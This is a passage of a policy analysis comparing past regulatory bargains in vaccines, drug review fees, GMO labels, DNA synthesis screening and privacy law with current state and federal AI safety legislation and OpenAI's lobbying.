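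Liability was the main issue in this dispute, whereas it was the main issue only briefly in the argument over AI bills in Illinois. The manufacturers' preferences probably changed very little. They were already losing money in court, so under the decision rule given earlier, the cost of having no law was high from the start. Congress was the main party to change its position. When companies began to leave the market, legislators faced the prospect that children would go without vaccines, which gave the manufacturers more bargaining power than objecting to a clause would have.

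Critics of the industry suspected that companies had exaggerated their legal risk to justify higher prices and win protection. Few of the families who sued had won at trial, though settlements and legal fees were also expensive. The parents gave up more than some of them had expected, because the Supreme Court decided in *Bruesewitz* that the Act blocks all claims that a company should have designed a safer vaccine.

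### Drug review fees: paying for speed

A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In the 1980s, reviews often took more than two years because the agency had too few staff. The Reagan and Bush administrations repeatedly proposed charging companies for reviews, and the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association opposed the idea. The money would have reduced the federal deficit or replaced existing taxpayer funding for the FDA, so companies would have paid without getting faster reviews.

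In 1992 the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, negotiated a different arrangement with the industry and Congress. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the fees went to the agency's drug reviews on top of its existing budget. The FDA could collect the fees only if Congress kept the agency's own funding at or above a set level. In letters to congressional committees, Kessler promised that by 1997 the agency would decide 90% of ordinary applications within twelve months and 90% of urgent ones within six. The fees would bring in about $330 million over five years and pay for roughly 600 more staff. The law expired after five years, so the companies could refuse to support its renewal if reviews had not sped up.

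The association backed this version because a faster review could be worth far more to a drug maker than the fee. The fee for a full application began at $100,000. If a new drug would earn its maker $5 million a month (an invented figure), a review that ended six months sooner would be worth $30 million, or 300 times the fee. Under the earlier proposals, the company would have paid the same kind of fee without getting a faster review.

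Other pressures also favored a deal. AIDS activists had been demanding faster approvals for years, and a 1990 budget law had capped federal spending, which made it unlikely that Congress would hire hundreds of reviewers with taxpayers' money. Companies that had hoped for better reviews at public expense were therefore less likely to get them in 1992 than in 1985. These pressures made a deal attractive at that moment, but the companies accepted this one after rejecting others because of how the money would be used. Makers of medical devices accepted a similar bargain in 2002 and makers of generic drugs in 2012, which makes it less likely that the politics of one year produced the result.

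Reviews became much faster, but Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. Critics also complain that an agency that is partly funded by companies and must renegotiate with them every five years has a reason to keep them content.

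### Labels for modified food: the effect of one small state

Food companies spent more than $40 million in 2012 to defeat a California ballot measure that would have required labels on genetically modified food. They defeated similar measures in Washington state in 2013 and in Oregon and Colorado in 2014. Oregon's failed by 837 votes. The companies argued that modified ingredients were safe and that a label would look like a warning.

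Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law in May 2014, to take effect in July 2016, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each product. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, sued, and in April 2015 a judge refused to suspend the law. The association also asked Congress to override state labelling laws and leave disclosure voluntary. The House passed such a bill in July 2015 by 275 votes to 150, but in March 2016 it fell well short of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate.

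Vermont has fewer than 700,000 people, but food companies ship through national warehouses and could not easily keep a separate package for one state. A few months before the deadline, General Mills, Mars, Kellogg and others announced that they would label their products nationwide. In June, Senators Pat Roberts and Debbie Stabenow agreed on a federal bill that required disclosure and overrode Vermont's law. Companies could disclose with words, a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The Grocery Manufacturers Association backed the bill, and President Obama signed it on 29 July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

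The companies' fallback had changed from no labels to Vermont's labels, and possibly to several states' conflicting ones. Nothing else that might explain the switch had changed much. The industry still said that modified food was safe, and no new study had persuaded it otherwise.

However, the federal law was also much milder than Vermont's. It allowed a scannable code, which is less visible than printed words, and set no fines for companies that broke the law. Companies therefore had reason to accept it both because its terms were milder and because Vermont's law would otherwise apply. The timing of Campbell Soup's decision helps to separate these reasons. The company, which had helped to pay for the 2012 campaign in California, announced in January 2016 that it would support compulsory federal labels. That was five months before the compromise appeared, so the scannable code cannot have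 persuaded it. Campbell said it wanted to be open with its customers, which may be true, but it also had to prepare for Vermont's deadline.

Because of the concessions, many consumer groups that had campaigned for labels for years opposed the federal law, and so did Vermont's two senators. The Organic Trade Association supported it, which angered some organic producers.

### Gene synthesis: an industry that wrote its own code

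Gene-synthesis companies make DNA from a sequence that a customer submits, usually online. Researchers use the DNA to develop vaccines and drugs, but somebody could also order the genes of a dangerous virus. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that in 2006 a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly checking the buyer.

The companies responded before governments required anything. A group of them worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, which began in October 2007. The group relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive, according to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology. Two rival associations produced codes in 2009. One, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, became the industry's main body. Its members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, check who the customer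 is, and supply regulated sequences only to verified laboratories.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* says the industry acted at least in part so that any government requirements would be "well-reasoned". But the companies did not treat their codes as a permanent substitute for law. In Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis*, Markus Fischer of the German company Entelechon predicted that legislation would probably complement the other association's code once the field matured. The companies' later support for compulsory screening is therefore a smaller change than it looks, because they had preferred to regulate themselves but had not led a campaign against a law.

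#### Why the code was not enough

The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. The rest of the market still matters, because a person with bad intentions needs only one careless supplier. The California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) cites a survey in which only 69 of more than 700 suppliers and equipment makers confirmed that they screened. It also describes a test in which researchers ordered dangerous sequences for customers of varying legitimacy. They found that neither membership of the consortium nor a supplier's statement that it screened guaranteed that such sequences would be kept from fraudulent companies or home addresses.

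*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024) explains that as DNA became cheaper and labour more expensive, companies that screened also found it harder to compete on cost with those that did not.

The two-firm model used earlier for climate policy shows how a law requiring screening could benefit a firm that already screens. Suppose firm A screens, at a cost of 1 per unit, and firm B does not. With the same invented market size of 12, A's profit is about 11.1 and B's is about 18.8. If a law makes B screen at the same cost, both earn about 13.4. A gains even though the law requires nothing new of it, so it could support the law without changing its mind about the risk.

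This only works if the law also reaches A's foreign competitors. *Practical Questions* warns that customers might otherwise turn to cheaper suppliers abroad. A rule that covers every sale to a customer in the country, wherever the DNA was made, removes most of the foreign suppliers' price advantage if officials can enforce it.

#### The federal bills

The federal government first used its purchasing power to encourage screening. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a screening framework, and researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy only from suppliers that followed it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took about a year and a half.

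In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, which would cover the whole market by having the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) lists endorsements from Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, which make or design DNA, and from Aclid, which sells screening tools. Aclid's support is the least surprising, because such a law would bring it customers. A related House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

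An open letter in June showed how far support had spread. The text, published in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory that session. It also encouraged states to consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines, so that their laws would not conflict. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page by FAI, one of the letter's organisers. The industry's signatories included the chief executive of Twist, the chair of the consortium's board, who also works for Twist, and the chief technology officer of ATUM. ATUM's website still carries the consortium's founding statement from 2009, so the company backed a voluntary code 17 years before it backed a compulsory one.

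On 5 November the White House finally replaced the 2024 framework. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding must buy DNA from certified suppliers, which will have to screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software verified by a federal agency. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years. Suppliers that sell only to private customers can still skip the checks. Both bills were still pending a week later.

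The new policy should strengthen the larger companies' interest in a law. A supplier that screens everybody because some of its customers have federal grants already bears most of the cost of complying with one, a cost that rivals with only private customers avoid. The companies endorsed S. 3741 nine months before this policy appeared, but the 2024 framework had already given them a weaker form of this incentive.

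#### California's AB 1864

California had tried twice before to regulate the sale of synthetic DNA. The first bill died in committee. The second, AB 70, would have required suppliers to join the consortium or have the state's health department verify their screening, so its members would have complied automatically. Gigi Gronvall, an academic at Johns Hopkins, testified in favour of the bill (*Testimony of Gigi Gronvall on AB70*, 2021). Newsom vetoed it that year, objecting to charging companies fees before the programme existed and questioning whether a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best answer to an international problem.

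As introduced in February 2026, Assemblymember Marc Berman's AB 1864 required suppliers of synthetic DNA and makers of benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, to follow the 2024 federal framework. The bill turned every "should" in that voluntary document into a requirement. The table draws on the California Assembly Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) for the original text, the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) for the May version, and the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) for the final law.

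| | February 2026 | 18 May 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can update the standard | State health department, by adopting federal rules at least as protective | Only the legislature | Only the legislature |
| Laboratories that merely buy DNA | Not mentioned | Expressly excluded | Expressly excluded |
| Screening of sequences as short as 50 nucleotides | From October 2026 | From October 2026 | From October 2027 |
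| Maximum fine per day | $1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

Biocom California, which represents life-science companies and research institutions, was the only registered opponent in April. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Gene Synthesis Equipment Manufacturers and Providers* (2026) recorded Biocom's position as "oppose unless amended". Biocom said the health department lacked the expertise for the "sweeping authority" it would receive, and that a federal framework would be better. It also objected to several technical requirements, including lowering the screening limit from 200 nucleotides to 50. The lower limit makes it harder to order a dangerous gene in short pieces but means checking far more orders.

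Berman's May amendments removed the health department's role and excluded customers, but left the technical duties alone. The Assembly's next analysis recorded no opposition to the new version, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) listed none received by 23 June. If Biocom was silent because it was satisfied, it cared more about an inexpert regulator with open-ended powers than about the cost of screening short sequences. Biocom's position on the same bill changed within a few weeks, so the amendments are a better explanation than any outside event. But Biocom dropped its opposition without registering support, and none of the analyses gives its reasons. Legislators may also have cut the department's role to save money, given Newsom's 2021 complaint about funding.

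The legislature later raised the maximum fine fivefold and delayed the duties on short sequences by a year. The Assembly gave final approval by 77 votes to none on 20 August, and Newsom signed the bill on 30 September. Only the attorney general can enforce it.

Because of the concession on updates, only the legislature can change the standard, so California's law still points to the 2024 framework, which the federal government replaced five weeks after Newsom signed it. The bill's sponsors had praised the health department's power to update the standard as a way to avoid conflicting requirements. Until legislators amend the Act, companies that sell to federally funded laboratories in California will have to follow the old framework under state law and the new policy under federal rules.

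No DNA manufacturer appears on California's April or June lists of supporters, although several had endorsed the federal bill. The lists don't show why. The open letter had encouraged states to consider rules based on federal guidelines, as AB 1864 does, so the companies whose leaders signed it probably did not object to state laws in principle. Anthropic did register its support for AB 1864, and OpenAI endorsed it in September. Anthropic told the Senate Health Committee that safeguards inside AI models needed to be paired with protections such as screening. That argument is reasonable, but neither company would have to screen anything under the bill, and it is easier to support a duty that falls on another industry.

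### How far the cases carry over to AI

The recombinant DNA case is the best of the five for studying the effect of evidence, because the proposed rules grew stricter while many scientists' fears were fading. The biologists were mostly asking about one well-understood bacterium, and they could test whether it survived in people or spread. AI developers, by contrast, release a new system every few months, and they can learn little about the next one from a reassuring test of the last. AI systems also broke into real companies' networks in 2026, which gave people more reason to worry, not less. NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants, but no single funder has that power over the large AI companies.

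The vaccine case comes closest to showing the effect of liability alone. It suggests that a liability shield is easier to pass when it offers something to the people who lose their right to sue. Families injured by vaccines got a compensation fund, while Illinois's SB 3444 would have given victims nothing. A similar fund for AI would be difficult to design. The harm from each vaccine injury is limited, and officials can estimate the number of injuries from the number of doses. An AI catastrophe might never happen, or it might cost more than a tax on the industry had raised. Legislators are also under less pressure to protect AI developers, because lawsuits have not driven these companies out of the market.

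Drug companies agreed to pay user fees for faster reviews because they could not sell a drug until the FDA approved it. American law does not require AI developers to get approval before a release, so they have no review to speed up. If Congress made testing before release compulsory, developers might accept a fee, and perhaps a stricter test, in return for enough expert staff and a firm deadline. Some drugs approved close to their deadlines later had safety problems, which is a reason not to let a model through automatically when the deadline passes.

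Vermont's label law shows how companies respond to a change in their alternative to a federal law more clearly than any AI case so far. AI developers, like food companies, prefer to sell one product nationwide. But food companies faced a fixed date after which their existing packages would be illegal in Vermont. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly require documents and reports, and a company can satisfy all three by following the strictest. They therefore put much less pressure on companies to accept a demanding federal law in exchange for preemption.

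The gene synthesis case shows companies' wish to bind their competitors apart from other motives, and Biocom's retreat is a smaller test of how much opponents dislike an open-ended regulator. Anthropic made a similar argument about competitors when it endorsed SB 53. But the DNA companies had used a common protocol for about 17 years before they asked Congress to impose it. Several software tools can do the screening, and in a comparison described by California's Senate Health Committee, all six that researchers tried detected more than 95% of the dangerous sequences in a federal test set. AI companies have no comparably accurate test for whether a model could cause a catastrophe. They can agree to publish their safety plans, as SB 53 requires, but somebody would have to develop such a test before a law could make them all pass it.

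## What moved opponents in privacy law?

Technology companies fought California's first general privacy law but mostly stood aside when the alternative was a stricter ballot measure. They then backed a milder law in Virginia, which lobbyists promoted in other states. The hardest dispute was usually over a private right of action, which lets individuals, not only the government, sue over violations. Chris Lehane of OpenAI says his campaign for matching state AI laws follows the industry's example in privacy.

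| Law or bill | Who could enforce it in court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric law, 2008 | Anyone whose rights a company violated | In force; damages cut in 2024 |
| California ballot measure, 2018 | Consumers and public officials | Withdrawn |
| California Consumer Privacy Act, 2018 | Attorney general; consumers only over data breaches | Enacted |
| Washington Privacy Act, 2019–21 | Attorney general; the House wanted private suits too | Failed |
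| Virginia law, 2021 | Attorney general only | Enacted |
| Federal bill, 2022 | Public officials; consumers after two years | No floor vote |
| Federal bill, 2026 | Public officials only | In committee in August 2026 |

### California: a statute in place of a ballot measure

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, proposed a November 2018 ballot initiative that would have let Californians learn what data companies held about them and stop its sale. Consumers could also have sued companies that broke the rules, and would not have had to prove harm after a security breach (KALW, 2018). Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others funded the opposition. By late June, opponents had raised $2.15 million and supporters had raised $3.05 million, nearly all of it from Mactaggart himself, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative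 (2018)*.

Facebook gave $200,000 in February to the campaign against the California privacy measure, then announced in April that it would give no more. Between those dates, news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on more than 80 million Facebook users. Supporters of the measure used the scandal against the company, according to CalMatters' *Facebook to stop spending money against California privacy measure* (2018). The measure's text did not change between February and April, so the scandal is a much better explanation for Facebook's decision than any concession. But Facebook did not come out in support of the measure. It told Governing only that it wanted to support "reasonable privacy measures in California", which did not commit it to this one.

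In California, sponsors can withdraw a ballot measure until the Secretary of State certifies it for the ballot, which had to happen by 28 June. Legislators offered to pass a privacy statute, AB 375, if Mactaggart withdrew his measure. He said he was "content either way", according to Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline*. The legislature passed the bill a few hours before the deadline, IAPP's *California passes landmark privacy legislation* reported, and he withdrew the measure.

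Companies had two reasons to prefer the statute to the ballot measure. First, legislators could amend the statute by an ordinary majority, but would have needed 70% of each house to change the measure once voters had approved it. The statute also would not take effect until 2020, which left time to amend it. Second, the statute let consumers sue only over data breaches, for damages of $100 to $750 per person for each incident. A breach affecting a million Californians could still cost a company $100 million or more, but consumers could not sue over a missing notice or an ignored request.

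Companies seldom reveal what they would prefer to a pending bill, but Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021) quotes an internal Amazon policy update from 2018 on the California bill: "We strongly prefer no regulation". If regulation became inevitable, Amazon planned to seek amendments that would narrow it as much as possible. Amazon replied that the story relied on early, incomplete drafts. The update fits the idea of a fallback set out earlier, because it shows a company planning to negotiate over a law it did not want.

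Mactaggart's group gave up protection against later changes, and legislators agreed to the first amendments within about two months. IAPP's *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature* notes that the group had known this would happen. The limit on private lawsuits remained, as a 2019 bill to allow them for every violation died in committee despite support from California's attorney general. In 2020 voters approved a ballot measure from Mactaggart that strengthened the law, created a privacy agency and made it harder for legislators to weaken the rules.

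### Washington's bill fails and Virginia's passes

Microsoft supported Washington State's privacy bill from the start. In *Laboratories of Capture*, a report for the campaign group Issue One, Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland describe how Microsoft's president phoned legislators in 2019 and one of the company's policy directors marked up the draft. The state attorney general's office asked for a private right of action, but legislators left it out. The bill died that April.

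In 2020 and 2021 the state Senate passed new versions of the bill that left enforcement to the attorney general. The House wanted individuals to be able to sue, and the two chambers could not agree. The people blocking the bill already thought it was too weak, so weakening it further would not have saved it.

Virginia's legislature passed a privacy bill in a few weeks. Senator David Marsden, who introduced it in January 2021, told Reuters that an Amazon lobbyist had given him the text. Microsoft and Amazon both testified for the bill. The Senate passed it 32 to 7 and the House of Delegates 89 to 9, according to Marmor and Reynolds (2021), who found that it borrowed some ideas from Washington's failed bill.

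Only the state attorney general can enforce Virginia's data protection law. The office must first notify the company, which then has 30 days to fix the problem. A company that fixes it in time pays no penalty. Otherwise the penalty is up to $7,500 per violation, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Virginia Contemplates Sweeping New Data Protection Law*. A company can therefore wait until it is caught to comply, and an understaffed office may not catch it.

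Amazon opposed California's privacy law but supported Virginia's, whose text its own lobbyist had supplied. Legislators therefore did not have to win the company over with concessions. A former employee told Reuters that Amazon had begun to put less effort into defeating bills and more into drafting ones it liked.

Consumer groups had little part in the drafting. A lawyer who advises one of them told Reuters that advocates learned of the bill only shortly before it passed. Consumer Federation of America (2021) said that the bill should be called the "business data protection act". Marsden called it a compromise and pointed out that Virginians had previously had no such rights, but he didn't compare it with the stronger bill that legislators might have passed if consumer groups had helped to write it.

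### How the Virginia model spread

By June 2026, 22 states had general privacy laws, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Many follow Virginia's model, in which the attorney general enforces the law and individuals cannot sue. These laws let people opt out of some uses of their data instead of setting firm limits on collecting it.

Lobbyists spread the model by offering legislators complete drafts. The State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, was especially active. Zeng and her co-authors report that a coalition lobbyist helped write Utah's 2022 law and appeared at its first hearing as counsel. Many state legislators work part-time and share a few staff, so a complete draft from someone who knows the other states' laws is hard to turn down.

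Connecticut's privacy bill became weaker before it passed. The Senate majority leader proposed a private right of action in 2020 and returned with a revised bill in 2021, but neither bill passed. In 2022 another senator negotiated a version with the coalition's Andrew Kingman, and it became law without a private right of action. Consumer Reports backed it, but one of its staff said it did so only to prevent something weaker. Consumer groups, like companies, can therefore support a bill for strategic reasons.

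Once several states had similar laws, companies could argue that a stricter bill would make a state an outlier. Kingman told Maine's legislators that a "clear state privacy template" already covered nearly a quarter of Americans and that one of their bills, which limited data collection and allowed private lawsuits, would isolate the state's economy. A Meta lobbyist had helped draft a milder rival bill, but neither bill passed.

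The industry coalition appears to have wanted the mildest law each state would accept, and to have asked for uniform state laws when that helped. In Montana in 2023, Kingman publicly praised a bill based on Connecticut's law but privately urged its Republican sponsor to abandon that model. Three months later he recommended the same model in Maryland.

Issue One wants stricter rules and chose its seven states to illustrate a pattern. Its report shows that lobbying grew, which does not prove that lobbying changed any vote. The sponsors' own accounts of who wrote the bills are much stronger evidence.

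Virginia's model has also lost some influence. Maryland passed a law in 2024 that limits what companies may collect, and Zeng and her co-authors found that no industry-written privacy bill passed anywhere in 2025. Private suits have returned for especially sensitive data. Washington allowed them in a 2023 law on health data, and Virginia did so in a law on reproductive and sexual health information, according to Mondaq's *Virginia Enacts Amendments to Consumer Protection Act*. Legislators in both states thus accepted private suits on a narrow subject, though they had not managed to pass them, or had not wanted them, for privacy in general.

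### The federal bargain of 2022

Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act in the House in June 2022. The compromise bill would have given companies one national law in place of most state privacy laws, and given consumers a right to sue.

Both offers had limits. Preemption would have left many state laws in place, including those on data breaches and general consumer protection, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Recently amended pending federal privacy legislation continues to receive support and criticism*. Consumers would have had to wait before they could sue, though a July revision cut the wait from four years to two, as WilmerHale's *Federal Privacy Proposal Advances Through House Committee* (2022) explained.

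The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 53 to 2 on 20 July. Two California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Díaz Barragán, voted against it (Hendrix, 2022, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Clears Committee*). Eshoo had tried to make the federal law a minimum that states could exceed (IAPP, *Is that a mirage or a real-life bipartisan privacy compromise*). The sponsors instead offered to let California's privacy agency enforce the federal law, which would still have overridden most of the state's own law.

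Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House and a representative from San Francisco, sided with the critics in early September. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022) called her statement a "potential death knell", and the House never voted on the bill.

Supporters and critics disagreed about whether a strong federal law now was worth giving up stronger state laws later. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation* argued that the state's pride in its law was blocking a strong national one. Danielle Citron, a law professor, defended Pelosi in an article republished by the University of Virginia School of Law, arguing that preemption would have stopped California from improving its protections as technology changed.

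Business groups were unhappy too. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed the private suits. The HR Policy Association (2022), which represents large employers, had got the exclusion of employee data it wanted but pointed to the state employment laws that would survive. *Despite historic milestone, US privacy legislation may need tweaks to become law* (Swift and Miller, 2022) reported that Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee in charge, was another obstacle. She thought the bill's enforcement was too weak.

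Pelosi's objection probably mattered most in the House, because she controlled the schedule and the committee had backed the bill almost unanimously despite the business complaints. If the bill had satisfied her by leaving California's law in place, companies would have had much less reason to accept private lawsuits.

Lori Trahan supported the 2022 bill and welcomed the committee's vote. Four years later, she co-wrote the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. Accepting preemption for AI was a smaller change for her than it seemed, because she had already been willing to trade state privacy laws for a strong federal one.

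### Why the federal offer got worse

A similar bipartisan bill collapsed in 2024. In April 2026 House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, which would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions and would not let consumers sue. According to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act*, the bill's drafters point out that most state laws do not allow private suits either. Virginia's model had become an argument for leaving private suits out of federal law.

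Business representatives preferred this version. The head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing in June that "the model is proven" (IANS, *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data*, 2026). Democrats and privacy groups objected that companies could collect any data they liked if they disclosed the purpose. In *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, Null (2026) called this version a major step back from earlier federal bills.

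Virginia's attorney general joined a coalition of 18 attorneys general and state agencies in opposing federal preemption of state privacy laws. His office's *Attorney General Jay Jones Opposes Federal Legislation* describes Virginia's privacy laws as strong and worth keeping. So even a mild state law can gain defenders among the officials who enforce it, which makes preemption harder to pass.

The bill was still in committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026). In June, House members of both parties had agreed to add privacy and data-broker provisions to a bill on children's internet safety, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026).

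Legal scholars had expected companies facing many state laws to ask Congress for a federal law to replace them, which J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman called "defensive preemption." Schwartz predicted in 2009 that this would shape privacy law, but he writes in *Data Privacy Federalism 3.0* (2026) that it mostly has not. He suggests that technology companies may distrust Congress and prefer state laws they already know.

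That would make sense if the state laws are mild and similar, as the earlier example of copied AI laws suggested. By 2026 a company already complied with about twenty state privacy laws, few of which allowed private lawsuits, so it had less reason than in 2022 to accept such lawsuits in a federal law. This is an inference from the bills, since no company has published its reasoning. Republican control of the House also helps to explain why the 2026 bill favoured business.

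### Illinois keeps the right to sue

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, before most companies used fingerprint and face scans. A company must publish a policy on storing and destroying biometric data and get people's consent before collecting it. Anyone whose rights the company violates can sue for up to $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless.

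The lawsuits became very expensive. Facebook settled one over face recognition for $650 million. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle that every scan made without consent was a separate violation. An employee who scans a fingerprint twice a day for 250 days would account for 500 violations, worth up to $500,000. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion.

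The court asked the legislature to reconsider the damages, and businesses also pressed for a change, according to Fisher Phillips' *Illinois Curtails Massive Damage Awards in Biometric Cases*. Legislators passed an amendment in May 2024, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it that August. A person can now recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way, as Reed Smith's *Illinois BIPA amendment brings relief to private entities* explains. That lowers the maximum in the example from $50 million to $100,000. A federal appeals court has applied the limit retroactively, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Limiting Damages Applies Retroactively*.

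Companies had wanted much more. But the right to sue was already law, so they needed a majority to remove it, while consumer advocates and trial lawyers only had to prevent that majority from forming. In Virginia, advocates needed a majority to create a right to sue. This difference probably explains the outcomes better than the merits of private suits, which were much the same in both states.

The amendment made the law cheaper for companies without giving them a reason to endorse it. It came after 16 years and a ruling that even the court found troubling. Opponents who expect to repeal an enforcement clause later may therefore wait a long time, so they have reason to fight hardest before a bill passes.

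A law that bars private suits can still be expensive for companies. Texas lets only its attorney general enforce its biometric law, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion to settle a case under it. Companies may still prefer public enforcement, because one official, rather than many individuals, decides whether to sue.

### What OpenAI took from the privacy campaign

Lehane told Politico in May 2026 that he had modelled his plan on the industry's recent successes in privacy, where lobbyists secured nearly identical state laws while Congress failed to act. He said he had been particularly successful working through governors, who worried about losing business from AI companies. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one party had engineered his decisions. OpenAI has also hired for the campaign. One new employee ran Amazon's public policy work in New York, and another, from Meta,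 will cover the Southeast, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

If AI law follows privacy law, states will copy a model that leaves enforcement to public officials. Companies will then argue that states seeking stricter laws are breaking up a national standard, and Congress will find it hard to pass anything stricter. Some of this has happened. The AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois do not let victims sue over breaches of the laws' main duties. OpenAI's advice to Massachusetts to copy Illinois resembled Kingman's advice to Maine. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned states against "policy creep" and told them to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

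But AI safety law has become stricter as it has spread. Privacy law began in California, and Virginia then passed a milder version, whereas Illinois took California's AI law and added yearly audits. Lehane now lists independent audits among the core elements that other states should copy. The privacy coalition had asked Montana for less than Connecticut's law required, while OpenAI asked Massachusetts to match the strictest AI safety law any state had passed.

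Companies also disagree more about AI than about privacy. Amazon and Microsoft supported Virginia's privacy bill, and banks, retailers, insurers and car dealers opposed Maine's stricter one, because nearly every business holds personal data. Frontier AI laws bind only a few developers, and one of them, Anthropic, wanted Massachusetts to go further than Illinois. A legislator who hears different advice from two leading companies is less likely to treat either company's draft as neutral expertise.

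Leaving a private right of action out of a law matters less for AI catastrophes than for privacy. Someone whose data a company sells without permission may struggle to prove a loss, so they may have no case unless a law gives them a special right to sue. The victim of an AI-assisted attack would have an obvious injury and could still sue for negligence, although proving the developer's fault might be difficult. Sponsors of an AI safety bill therefore give up less than sponsors of a privacy bill when they drop the private right of action, provided the bill leaves ordinary negligence claims alone, which Illinois's SB 3444 does not.

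Federal AI bills have not yet followed the privacy pattern either. The SECURE Data Act, a federal privacy bill, largely adopts what most state privacy laws already contain, according to Clark Hill's *Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require licensed auditors, which no state does. The pattern may still appear, since only three states had enacted frontier AI laws by the autumn of 2026, compared with 22 that had enacted privacy laws.

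The next states to act, particularly Republican ones, will be a better test of whether OpenAI's strategy differs in substance from the privacy campaign. Utah's privacy law is among the weakest in the country, and Lehane expects AI laws in Republican states to put more emphasis on children's safety. Asking a state such as Georgia for the same audits that OpenAI praised in Illinois would show that its strategy does differ. If it accepts a law without audits, as the privacy coalition probably would have, the Illinois audits will look more like a concession it made to get that state's law.
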